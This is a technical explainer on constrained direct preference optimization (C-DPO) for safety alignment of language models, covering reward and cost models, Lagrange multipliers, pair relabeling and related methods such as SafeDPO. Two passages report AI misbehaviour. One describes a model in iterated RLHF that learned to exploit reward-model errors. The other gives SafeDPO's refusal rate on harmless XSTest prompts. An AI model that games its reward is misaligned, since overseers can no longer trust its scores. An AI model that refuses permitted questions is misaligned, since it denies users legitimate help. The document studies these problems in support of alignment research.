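# Constrained direct preference optimization with relabeled pairs and an iteratively updated Lagrange multiplier

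## The constrained problem and the training loop in outline

Constrained direct preference optimization fine-tunes a language model to make its answers as helpful as possible while keeping their average harmfulness under a chosen limit. It uses two learned scores, one for helpfulness and one for harmfulness, and a Lagrange multiplier, which sets how heavily harmfulness counts against helpfulness. In each round, a training program ranks the two answers in each stored pair by the combined score, trains the model on those rankings, measures how harmful the new model's answers are, and adjusts the multiplier for the next round. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) introduced the method as Constrained DPO, or C-DPO, in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*.

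Given a prompt $x$, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response $y$. A policy, written $\pi(y|x)$, is the model viewed as this probability distribution. Training starts from a reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a model already fine-tuned on example answers.

### Preference pairs and the two scores

The raw material is the preference pair: one prompt, two responses, and a label for which response an annotator preferred. To turn such labels into a numerical score, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, under which the probability of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two scores:

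$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises that chance to about 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88%. A reward model is a neural network that maps a prompt and a response to a score $r$. It is trained to minimize the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ is the other one, so it learns scores that make the observed labels likely.

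A single preference label is ambiguous when helpfulness and safety conflict. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A complete, well-structured answer is more helpful, but a refusal that mentions the legal risks is safer. An annotator who must pick the "better" answer has to weigh helpfulness against safety, and the label doesn't record how they did so.

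*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the dataset that C-DPO uses, collects separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. Its questions come from earlier red-teaming collections, which contain prompts that people wrote to draw out harmful answers. The small open model Alpaca-7B generated several answers to each question. Crowdworkers first checked each question and answer together against 14 categories of harm and marked the pair safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked the answers to each question once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, always placing safe answers above unsafe ones in the harmlessness ranking. The larger release holds 333,963 safety annotations and 361,903 comparisons on each criterion. The comparisons are noisy. Crowdworkers agreed on the safety label about 82% of the time, but on only 62% of helpfulness comparisons and 61% of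 harmlessness comparisons, where random guessing would produce roughly 50% agreement.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a related dataset from the same research group, extends the design. It covers 44,600 prompts and 265,000 question-and-answer items, with 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity, and combines human and AI labeling.

In the BeaverTails experiments, GPT-4 preferred a model trained on separate labels to the original Alpaca-7B in 86% of comparisons for helpfulness and 83% for harmlessness. A model trained on one mixed ranking reached 65% and 69%. The two models also differed in training algorithm, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to the labels. On PKU-SafeRLHF, where the same confound applies, separate labels led by at most six percentage points on either criterion, and on one of three models the lead in harmlessness was under half a point. The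 stronger reason to use separate labels here is that a constraint on harmfulness needs a measure of harmfulness that helpfulness does not affect.

That measure comes from a second network, the cost model, which outputs a score $c$ that is higher for more harmful responses. Comparisons alone would not be enough to train it, because the Bradley-Terry model depends only on differences between scores, and these do not change when the same amount is added to the scores of all responses to a prompt. This is harmless for a reward model, where only the ordering and the gaps matter. But requiring the average cost to be at most zero is meaningless unless the zero point is fixed.

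Dai and colleagues fix the zero with the safety labels. Let $y_1$ be the more harmful response of a pair and $y_2$ the less harmful one, and let $s_i$ be $+1$ if annotators marked response $i$ unsafe and $-1$ if they marked it safe. The cost model minimizes the average of

$$-\log\sigma\big(c(x,y_1)-c(x,y_2)\big) \;-\; \log\sigma\big(s_1\,c(x,y_1)\big) \;-\; \log\sigma\big(s_2\,c(x,y_2)\big).$$

The first term is the usual comparison. The other two push the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. They also fit the Bradley-Terry model, if one imagines a virtual response that sits exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and has cost zero: each safety label then amounts to a comparison with that response, and nobody ever has to write it. (The formula in *PKU-SafeRLHF* keeps only the two labeling terms, although the accompanying text describes them as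 an addition to the comparison loss.)

There is decent evidence that the cost model's zero falls at the border between safe and unsafe answers. On held-out data, Ji, Liu and colleagues found that the sign of the cost matched the human safety label 95.6% of the time. Ji, Hong and colleagues asked annotators to grade the safety of answers and found that the cost score crossed zero between grades 3 and 4, the border between unsafe and safe on their scale. The cost model is weaker at ranking responses by harmfulness. It picked the more harmful of two BeaverTails responses 74.4% of the time, against 78.1% for the reward model on helpfulness. This matters because the constraint limits the average score, which depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their signs.

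### The constrained problem

With both scores in hand, the goal takes the form of an optimization problem:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big] \le C_{\text{limit}}.$$

The expectations are over prompts from the dataset and responses that the policy generates. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the average of $\log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))$ over the policy's responses, and it is zero when the two policies agree. The weight $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from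 collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

The constraint limits only the average cost of the policy's responses, so a policy can satisfy it and still produce unsafe ones. For example, nine responses at a cost of −2 and one at +15 average −0.3, which satisfies a limit of zero although one answer in ten is badly unsafe. Dai and colleagues began with a stricter constraint, that every response the policy could produce must have a cost of at most zero. They replaced it with a condition on the average because guaranteeing the safety of all possible responses is not straightforward with reinforcement learning. They also include an adjustable offset that can make the limit negative, which leaves more margin but still controls only the average. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) still lists an expected-cost constraint, handled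 by alternating updates of the policy and multiplier, as a representative approach.

The usual way to handle such a constraint is to move it into the objective as a penalty. The result is the Lagrangian,

$$J(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big) - \lambda\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big] - C_{\text{limit}}\Big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

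The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how much reward is subtracted for each unit of cost, the measure of harmfulness. At $\lambda = 0$, harmfulness carries no penalty and training optimizes for helpfulness alone. If $\lambda$ is too low, the best policy exceeds the cost limit, and if it is too high, the policy loses more helpfulness than the limit requires. The right value depends on the scores, the data and the limit, so it generally can't be known in advance.

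The dual function $g(\lambda)$ is the highest value of the Lagrangian that any policy reaches at a given $\lambda$. For a policy that respects the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so the penalty term never lowers the objective. Hence $g(\lambda)$ is at least as large as the best value of the original problem for every $\lambda \ge 0$. If some policy stays strictly below the limit, the smallest value of $g$ over all non-negative $\lambda$ equals that best value (strong duality). The original problem therefore splits into an easier problem, finding the best policy at a fixed $\lambda$, and a search for the single number $\lambda$ that minimizes $g$.

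### The best policy at a fixed multiplier

For a fixed $\lambda$, reward and cost merge into one combined score,

$$r_\lambda(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y),$$

and the term $\lambda C_{\text{limit}}$ is a constant that does not affect which policy is best. For a single prompt, the task is to maximize the policy's average of $r_\lambda(x,y) - \beta\log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into minimizing the average of

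$$\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\, r_\lambda(x,y).$$

Now define a candidate policy by reweighting the reference policy:

$$\pi^*_\lambda(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z_\lambda(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

Here $Z_\lambda(x)$, the partition function, is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp(r_\lambda(x,y)/\beta)$ over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this definition turns the quantity to minimize into $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_\lambda) - \log Z_\lambda(x)$. The $\log Z_\lambda(x)$ term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL term is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy at this $\lambda$ is $\pi^*_\lambda$.

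A small change in the multiplier can have a large effect, at least on the ideal policy that the formula describes. Raising $\lambda$ by $\delta$ multiplies the odds of a response with cost $c$, relative to a response with cost zero, by $\exp(-\delta c/\beta)$. Liu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1, so raising $\lambda$ by 0.1 cuts the relative odds of a response with cost 1 to about 37% of their previous value.

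Nobody can compute that policy directly. The partition function is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, far too many to enumerate.

### From the formula to a training loss

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, avoids the sum. Rafailov and colleagues derived it for a plain reward, which corresponds to $\lambda = 0$, and the algebra is the same for the combined score. Taking logarithms of the formula for the best policy and solving for the score gives

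$$r_\lambda(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*_\lambda(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z_\lambda(x).$$

The troublesome term depends on the prompt but not on the response. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, and in that difference $\beta\log Z_\lambda(x)$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus. It cancels. What remains is a preference probability that involves only the policy and the reference policy, and a program can compute both for any given response. Fitting that probability to labeled pairs gives the DPO loss, the average of

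$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right).$$

The DPO loss is the same logistic loss that trains a reward model, with the policy's log-ratios in place of the reward model's scores. Training on it is supervised learning on a fixed set of pairs, with no reinforcement learning.

The derivation assumes, though, that the labels follow the score the policy should maximize, which in the constrained problem is $r - \lambda c$. As Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) point out in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, annotators produced one set of preferences according to $r$ and another according to $c$, but none according to $r - \lambda c$. Collecting such labels from people would hardly be practical, since annotators would have to apply a numerical trade-off between help and harm that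 changes whenever $\lambda$ does.

Training on the helpfulness labels alone solves the problem with $\lambda = 0$, which ignores the safety constraint. When Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with DPO on pairs ranked only by reward, the average reward on test prompts rose from 1.78 to 6.16. The average cost also rose, from 10.63, already well on the unsafe side of zero, to 12.45.

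C-DPO computes the missing labels. Pretrained reward and cost models score both responses in each stored pair, and the response with the higher combined score at the current $\lambda$ becomes the preferred one. C-DPO therefore loses part of DPO's original appeal, that it needs no separate reward model, and Liu and colleagues list the dependence on pretrained models as a limitation. PD-DPO, proposed by Du and colleagues, instead keeps the human harmlessness labels and rearranges the loss so that a model already trained for helpfulness supplies the reward information.

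### Where the loop came from

C-DPO began as a short workshop paper from Tulane University replying to Safe RLHF. Dai and colleagues had posed the constrained problem for language models and solved it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, while updating $\lambda$ alongside the policy. Liu and colleagues kept the objective and the multiplier but objected that reinforcement learning is computationally demanding and often unstable, especially with constraints. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) criticize this family of methods for the same reasons in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*.

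The saving comes from replacing the reinforcement learning step with supervised training on pairs whose scores are computed once and stored. C-DPO and Safe RLHF require the same number of models, which Du and colleagues count as three: a reward model, a cost model and the policy. Liu and colleagues trained on a single GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory.

One round of C-DPO goes as follows:

1. Relabel the stored pairs by the combined score $r - \lambda c$ at the current $\lambda$.
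2. Train a policy on the relabeled pairs with the DPO loss, measured against the reference policy.
3. Generate responses with the trained policy, score them, and average their reward and cost.
4. Raise $\lambda$ if the average cost is above the limit, and lower it if the average is below.
5. Save the policy with its two averages, and begin the next round with the new $\lambda$.

After a fixed number of rounds, the algorithm returns the saved policy with the highest average reward among those whose average cost met the limit.

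## Scoring the response pairs and relabeling them

C-DPO stores the reward and cost of every response, so relabeling a pair for a new multiplier takes only simple arithmetic on four numbers.

### The stored scores

The training data is a random sample of 15,000 entries from the BeaverTails training set. Liu and colleagues keep each entry's prompt and two responses but replace the human annotations with the reward and cost of each response. So even at $\lambda = 0$, the labels follow the reward model's ranking, which does not always agree with the human helpfulness labels.

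Both score models are open 7-billion-parameter networks that stay fixed in every round. Their developers trained them on all of BeaverTails, which includes the 15,000 stored pairs, so their scores for these pairs are probably more accurate than their scores for new responses, such as those the policy generates when its cost is measured later in the round.

C-DPO uses hard labels: the response with the higher combined score wins, however small its lead. (The tie rule as printed makes the same response both chosen and rejected. This does no damage, because the two terms in the DPO loss cancel and the pair has no effect on training.)

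### When a label flips

Call the more helpful response in a pair A and the other one B. Let $\Delta r = r(A) - r(B)$, which is positive, and $\Delta c = c(A) - c(B)$, which can have either sign. A's lead in the combined score is

$$\Delta_\lambda = \Delta r - \lambda\,\Delta c.$$

A wins while this lead is positive. The lead is a straight line in $\lambda$ and crosses zero at

$$\lambda = \frac{\Delta r}{\Delta c},$$

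the pair's flip point. Since $\lambda$ is never negative, the flip point matters only if it is positive, which means that the more helpful response is also the more harmful one. If A is at least as harmless as B, A wins at every $\lambda$.

| $\Delta r$ | $\Delta c$ | Flip point | Winner at $\lambda = 0.05$ | Winner at $\lambda = 0.3$ | Winner at $\lambda = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 | A | A | B |
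| 1 | 10 | 0.1 | A | B | B |
| 2 | −1 | none | A | A | A |

In the pair (1, 10), A scores one point higher than the other response on reward but ten points higher on cost, so even a small multiplier reverses the label. In the pair (2, −1), A has both higher reward and lower cost, so there is no trade-off.

These three pairs can produce only three different labeled datasets, one for $\lambda$ below 0.1, one for $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.5, and one for $\lambda$ above 0.5. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.15 to 0.45 triples the penalty on cost but changes no labels, while raising it from 0.49 to 0.51 changes one of the three. With 15,000 pairs, the dataset still changes in jumps, though much smaller ones. Each pair flips at most once as $\lambda$ rises from zero, so there are at most 15,001 different datasets. The ideal policy $\pi^*_\lambda$, in contrast, changes smoothly with $\lambda$. This mismatch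 also affects how the multiplier settles from round to round.

Raising $\lambda$ also has no further effect once it is above the highest flip point in the data, because every pair whose costs differ already favors the less harmful response. If the policy still exceeds the cost limit then, relabeling can't push it any harder toward less harmful responses. PD-DPO, the variant by Du and colleagues, has no flip points, because $\lambda$ enters its loss as a continuous factor and the labels never change.

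### What the equivalence proof requires

DPO minimizes a loss on labeled pairs, while the constrained problem calls for the policy that maximizes the Lagrangian at the current $\lambda$. It isn't obvious that these are the same policy. Liu and colleagues prove in their Proposition 2 that they are, under two conditions:

1. The model behind the new labels is the Bradley-Terry model for the combined score, so that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r_\lambda(x,y_1) - r_\lambda(x,y_2))$.
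2. The relabeled dataset is large enough, and fits that model well enough, that a reward model trained on it would recover $r_\lambda$.

The proof builds on the derivation of DPO, in which the DPO loss of a policy equals the Bradley-Terry loss of the matching score function. It also uses the fact that every policy $\pi$ has such a score function, for example $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. If some policy had a lower DPO loss than $\pi^*_\lambda$, its score function would have a lower Bradley-Terry loss than $r_\lambda$, which contradicts the assumption that $r_\lambda$ has the lowest. Huang and colleagues, who rely on the same result, add that the network must be flexible enough to represent the best policy.

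Hard labels break the second condition, the one about fit. To see why, take a single pair and let $m$ be the policy's margin, the quantity inside the DPO loss:

$$m = \beta\log\frac{\pi(A|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(B|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B|x)}.$$

If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, the average loss on this pair is

$$-\sigma(\Delta_\lambda)\log\sigma(m) - \sigma(-\Delta_\lambda)\log\sigma(-m).$$

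The expected loss has slope $\sigma(m) - \sigma(\Delta_\lambda)$ in the margin $m$, so it is lowest at $m = \Delta_\lambda$. The trained policy then reproduces the gap between the two scores, as the formula for $\pi^*_\lambda$ requires. If A always wins, the loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$. Its slope, $-\sigma(-m)$, is negative everywhere, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows and has no minimum. Collecting more data would not help, because every copy of the pair would get the same label.

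Hard labels discard the size of the gap, so a pair with a lead of 0.04 gets the same label and the same loss as a pair with a lead of 40. They also discard the overall scale of the scores. Multiplying both the rewards and the costs by ten changes no label, although in the Lagrangian it would affect the best policy in the same way as dividing $\beta$ by ten. So under hard labels $\beta$ no longer sets the trade-off between score points and distance from the reference policy. In practice the margins stay finite because training stops after a fixed number of steps and one network has to fit all the pairs.

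This weakness affects DPO in general, not only C-DPO. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) cites Azar and colleagues' observation that dropping the learned reward model removes a source of regularization, so DPO can drift toward policies that always give the same answer. *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning* (2024) explains that under the Bradley-Terry model, no finite reward gap fits the data when one response always wins, so training overfits the labels and ignores the KL penalty. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) still lists DPO as prone to overfitting.

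Azar and colleagues' remedy, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the logistic loss with a squared loss around a fixed target margin. This would keep the margins in C-DPO finite but would not restore the lost information, since every pair would have the same target regardless of its gap.

### Sampled labels, soft labels and regression

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels should ideally be drawn at random from the Bradley-Terry model, in a sufficiently large dataset, and call their rule a simplification that saves computation. Drawing the labels would take almost no computation, only one random number per pair, but a dataset large enough for the theory would take much more.

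Huang and colleagues sample the labels in MoCAN, which fixes $\lambda$ before training and so relabels only once. For each pair, they compute $\sigma(\Delta_\lambda)$ and label A the winner with that probability. At $\lambda = 0.4$, A wins the pair (2, 4) about 60% of the time and the pair (2, −1) about 92% of the time, while B wins the pair (1, 10) about 95% of the time. Over many similar pairs, how often A wins reflects the size of the gap, which hard labels don't record.

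But each stored pair's label is sampled only once. If a network is flexible enough to memorize individual pairs, a sampled label can push a pair's margin as far as a hard label does, and for the pair (2, 4) it would push the margin in the wrong direction 40% of the time.

Soft labels remove this noise by keeping both possible outcomes of each pair and weighting their losses by $\sigma(\Delta_\lambda)$ and $\sigma(-\Delta_\lambda)$. This gives exactly the average loss above, with its minimum at $m = \Delta_\lambda$ even for a single pair. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) calls this technique preference distillation and credits it to Yun and colleagues (2025). Soft labels would also remove the jumps in C-DPO. As $\lambda$ goes from 0.49 to 0.51, the soft label of the pair (2, 4) moves from 51% to 49% in favor of A, while the hard label reverses.

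Another option is to skip probabilities and fit the margin directly to the gap by minimizing $(m - \Delta_\lambda)^2$. REBEL, summarized in *Beyond RLHF* (2025), does this for a single reward, using fresh batches of responses from the current policy. It measures the log-ratios against the previous round's policy, but C-DPO would have to use the fixed reference policy, because $\pi^*_\lambda$ is a reweighting of that policy. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* also advises against using the previous policy as the reference when DPO trains on a model's own responses.

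With exact scores and a flexible enough network, soft labels and regression lead to the same policy, but they treat pairs with very large score gaps differently. Gaps of 10 and 20 both correspond to a probability of almost exactly one, so soft labels hardly distinguish them. In regression, the squared loss keeps growing with the error in the predicted gap, so a few pairs with extreme scores can dominate training.

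For clear-cut pairs, the choice between hard and sampled labels probably matters less in practice than the theory suggests. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the responses of the supervised fine-tuned model had a spread of about 7 points in reward and 20 in cost. If the stored pairs vary similarly, many have gaps of several points. At a gap of 5, the Bradley-Terry probability is 99.3%, so a sampled label would nearly always match the hard one. The two would disagree mostly on pairs close to their flip points. Liu and colleagues tested only hard labels, so their results don't show how much the choice matters.

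Sampled and soft labels also depend on how well calibrated the scores are. Responses with a predicted 80% chance of winning should win about 80% of the time. Huang and colleagues checked this against human preferences for the two score models that C-DPO uses. They also checked the log-probabilities of two DPO-trained models, one trained for helpfulness and one for safety, which can be used instead of score models. The score models were better calibrated overall. They think this partly explains why PeCAN, their method built on the log-probabilities, did slightly worse than MoCAN.

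### Problems in the pairs and the scores

In some pairs both responses are unsafe. The labeling rule still prefers one, and training raises its probability relative to the other. Ranking the less harmful response higher is useful, but the label depends only on the differences in reward and cost. A pair with costs 12 and 8 gets the same label as a pair with costs −8 and −12 and the same rewards, although both responses are unsafe in the first pair and safe in the second. When both are unsafe, the pair contains no refusal or other safe answer for training to favor. The rule can also prefer the more harmful response. If the response with cost 12 has a reward 2 higher than the response with cost 8, it wins at every $\lambda$ below 0.5.

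The two score models also use different scales. With the spreads above, $\lambda c$ varies as much as the reward when $\lambda$ is about 0.36, so a $\lambda$ of 0.4 does not mean that safety counts for 40% as much as helpfulness. Doubling every cost score and the cost limit would halve the right $\lambda$ and leave the labels unchanged. Because $\lambda$ depends on these scales, a value found with one pair of score models does not carry over to another.

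If an error raises every cost score by the same amount, the labels don't change, but the average cost that C-DPO compares with an absolute limit rises by that amount. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring an improvement in safety over the reference model instead of an absolute level of safety, so the error cancels in the constraint too.

Errors that differ between the two responses change labels, especially near the flip point. If the true reward and cost differences are 2 and 4, but the cost model estimates the cost difference as 3, the flip point moves from 0.5 to about 0.67, and the label is wrong for every $\lambda$ in between. Since $\lambda$ also multiplies the cost model's errors, a larger $\lambda$ makes the labels depend more on the cost model, which is worse at ranking responses than the reward model. A small error near the flip point shifts a soft label's probability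 by a few points but completely reverses a hard label. Because the scores are computed only once, the same errors recur in every round instead of averaging out.

Huang and colleagues bound the harm that score errors cause when the policy exactly solves the constrained problem under the estimated scores. If the typical errors in the reward and safety differences are $\varepsilon_r$ and $\varepsilon_g$, the loss in the objective is at most proportional to $\varepsilon_r$ and the shortfall in safety is at most proportional to $\varepsilon_g$. They measure these errors on the reference policy's responses, and the constants of proportionality grow as the policy moves away from the reference policy. Because the theorem concerns the exact solution, it doesn't cover the extra error that hard labels introduce.

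### Relabeling by safety flags

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, do without scores and without a multiplier. They use the human annotations that C-DPO sets aside, the helpfulness label and the two safety flags:

- If the more helpful response is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, the two swap places.
- If both are unsafe, the pair is dropped.

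The rule comes from the stricter version of the constrained problem, which forbids every unsafe response. Kim and colleagues treat the reward of an unsafe response as minus infinity. A safe response then beats an unsafe one with probability one, so mixed pairs get a hard label. Two safe responses keep their ordinary helpfulness label. For two unsafe responses the difference in reward is undefined, but Kim and colleagues argue that such pairs have zero weight because the best policy would never produce either response. The derivation assumes that the reference policy answers each prompt safely with at least some minimum probability, a condition that refusals can satisfy.

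No single $\lambda$ in C-DPO reproduces this rule. Suppose A and B in the pair (2, 4) have costs of 3 and −1, so A is unsafe and B is safe. At $\lambda = 0.4$, C-DPO prefers the unsafe response, while SafeDPO swaps the labels. Now suppose the responses in the pair (1, 10) have costs of −2 and −12, so both are safe. C-DPO prefers the less helpful one because its cost is lower, while SafeDPO keeps the more helpful one. In effect, SafeDPO uses an infinite multiplier for mixed pairs and a multiplier of zero for safe ones.

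In exchange, it loses the adjustable cost limit and any distinction between mild and severe harm. It also relies heavily on the flags. Annotators sometimes disagree on these, and one wrong flag can reverse a label or remove a pair.

Kim and colleagues tested the rule on about 27,000 training pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and used a separate cost model to judge the safety of the responses. Their 7-billion-parameter SafeDPO model answered safely 97% of the time, compared with 39% for a model trained with DPO on the helpfulness labels. Removing every pair whose preferred response was unsafe raised the share of safe answers from DPO to only 50.5%, so most of the gain did not come from filtering. SafeDPO's loss also includes a term that widens the margin between safe and unsafe responses, but adding this term to the filtered version raised its share to only 62%.

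Pairs with two unsafe responses seem to have done limited damage in these tests. DPO on the human harmlessness labels, which keeps such pairs, reached 94% with the same extra term. But it was less helpful than SafeDPO, scoring 3.4 to 4.9 on a scale where the starting model scores 0 and DPO on helpfulness labels scores 10.

Kim and colleagues did not test C-DPO, but they trained models with MoCAN, which also relabels pairs by a combined score. These models answered safely only 40% to 50% of the time at multipliers from 0.1 to 2. They started from a different reference model, so the labeling rule may not explain the whole difference.

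SafeDPO's strictness makes the model refuse more harmless questions. The XSTest benchmark includes 250 safe prompts, some of which look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill someone in a video game. The SafeDPO model fully or partly refused 12.4% of them, compared with 1.2% to 3.2% for models trained with three methods that limit only the expected cost. On the benchmark's 200 unsafe prompts, all of the SafeDPO model's answers were safe, compared with about 85% for the other three.

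## Training the policy in each round

Once the pairs have labels for the current multiplier, C-DPO trains a policy on them with the ordinary DPO loss. This step is the same as in unconstrained DPO, so it has the same known weaknesses on fixed data.

### C-DPO's training settings

Liu and colleagues fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on BeaverTails to get the reference policy. They chose this dataset because it makes the model familiar with safety topics and leaves it able to give both harmful and harmless answers. The stored pairs also come from BeaverTails, so the reference policy should give their responses a reasonable probability. This helps because, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* warns, the score implied by DPO, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, is poorly calibrated for responses that the reference policy almost never produces.

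Training uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns small matrices that it adds to some of them. Liu and colleagues list seven kinds of layer to adapt, but only three of the names (the query, key and value projections) match layers in the standard version of Llama 2. If the program skipped the others, training changed about 6 million parameters, less than 0.1% of the model.

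| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| $\beta$ | 0.1 |
| LoRA rank | 8 |
| Pairs per step | 16 (four batches of 4) |
| Maximum steps | 3,000 |
| Learning rate | 0.0005, with 100 warm-up steps and a cosine schedule |
| Maximum length | 512 tokens for the prompt, 1,024 with the response |
| Rounds | 15 |
| Hardware | one A100 GPU with 40 GB of memory |

At 16 pairs per step, 3,000 steps cover 48,000 pairs, or about 3.2 passes over the 15,000 stored pairs. If each of the 15 rounds uses all 3,000 steps, the run takes 45,000 steps and makes 48 passes over the same responses. Huang and colleagues cite this repeated training as the drawback of C-DPO, and MoCAN avoids it by fixing $\lambda$ before training the policy.

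### Restarting or continuing

Liu and colleagues use the supervised fine-tuned model as the reference policy in the loss in every round. They do not say whether each round starts training from that model or from the previous round's policy. They list the supervised fine-tuned model as the starting model in their settings, which suggests a restart, but they also describe each round as an update of the current policy, which suggests that training continues from the previous round. It is also unclear whether the limit of 3,000 steps applies to each round and whether the learning-rate schedule starts over.

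The starting point affects the trained policy because training stops after a limited number of steps and the loss has no minimum with hard labels. It does not affect the ideal policy $\pi^*_\lambda$, which depends only on the scores, the multiplier, $\beta$ and the reference policy.

Restarting requires a full training run per round, but the resulting policy depends only on the current $\lambda$ and on chance. Liu and colleagues use one random seed throughout, so restarted rounds could use the pairs in the same order, and differences between their policies would come mostly from the changed labels. Restarting suits the multiplier update, which treats the measured cost as a result of the current $\lambda$.

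Continuing from the previous round's policy takes less compute. When $\lambda$ changes only a little, only the pairs with flip points between its old and new values change labels, so a few steps might be enough. Du and colleagues take this approach in the adaptive version of PD-DPO. They start from a model already trained at $\lambda = 2$ and run only 20 more steps with a batch size of 16, which takes less than an hour on four GPUs.

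The drawback is that the policy then depends on the sequence of values $\lambda$ has taken, not just its current value. If a pair's label never flips, every round of training increases its margin, so the policy in round 12 can be much further from the reference policy than the one in round 3, even if $\lambda$ is the same. If a pair's label does flip, its margin starts the new round with the wrong sign, and training first has to reverse it.

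In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a 410-million-parameter model with PPO over four rounds and compared different starting points for each round. Restarting from the supervised fine-tuned model was the most robust option. When they continued from the last policy, the model learned to exploit errors in the reward model and did not recover. Its average score from a larger reward model, which stood in for human judgment, did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. But restarting also limited how much the policy could gain from further optimization. Unlike C-DPO, their setup involved collecting new preferences and retraining the reward model in each round.

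Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested DPO itself in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave a small Qwen model a trait, such as superstitious optimism, then repeatedly trained it to prefer the latest model's answers to the original model's. The trait often grew stronger when each round continued from the last model, in some runs to an extreme, but mostly did not grow when each round restarted. In the one exception, which combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, growth stopped after the second round. The effect is probably weaker in C-DPO, where the responses are fixed and the labels come from separate score models. Roe and colleagues also changed the reference policy along with the starting point, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

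### Why the reference policy should stay fixed

A program can continue from the last policy and still measure divergence from the original reference. Many iterative versions of DPO instead make the last policy the new reference, and this changes the problem. With exact training, each round would multiply the previous policy's probabilities by $\exp(r_{\lambda_t}(x,y)/\beta)$, up to normalization, where $\lambda_t$ is the multiplier in round $t$. After $T$ rounds, the result is

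$$\pi_T(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{T}{\beta}\big(r(x,y)-\bar\lambda\, c(x,y)\big)\Big),$$

where $\bar\lambda$ is the average of the multipliers so far. After 15 rounds with $\beta = 0.1$, this is the policy that a single round would produce with $\beta$ at about 0.007. The KL penalty has become 15 times weaker, and the policy's cost reflects the average multiplier instead of the current one.

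*TPMM-DPO* (2026) raises the same concern about iterative DPO in general, that the objective changes whenever the reference does and errors from noisy labels carry over into the next round. Other papers report benefits from moving the reference. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) resets it between stages so that the KL penalty starts again from zero and the model has room to learn from harder examples. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024), models trained with a moving reference did much better at mathematics than those trained with a fixed one, although the variety of their solutions fell quickly.

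C-DPO's constrained problem defines the best policy by its divergence from the original model, so the reference must stay fixed to preserve that definition. A moving reference may well work better when the only aim is a higher score.

### What DPO can get wrong on fixed pairs

With C-DPO's hard labels, training keeps widening the gap between the implied scores of the two responses in a pair. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, cite a finding by Fisch and colleagues that DPO's implied scores tend toward infinity, often leaving even the preferred responses with almost no probability.

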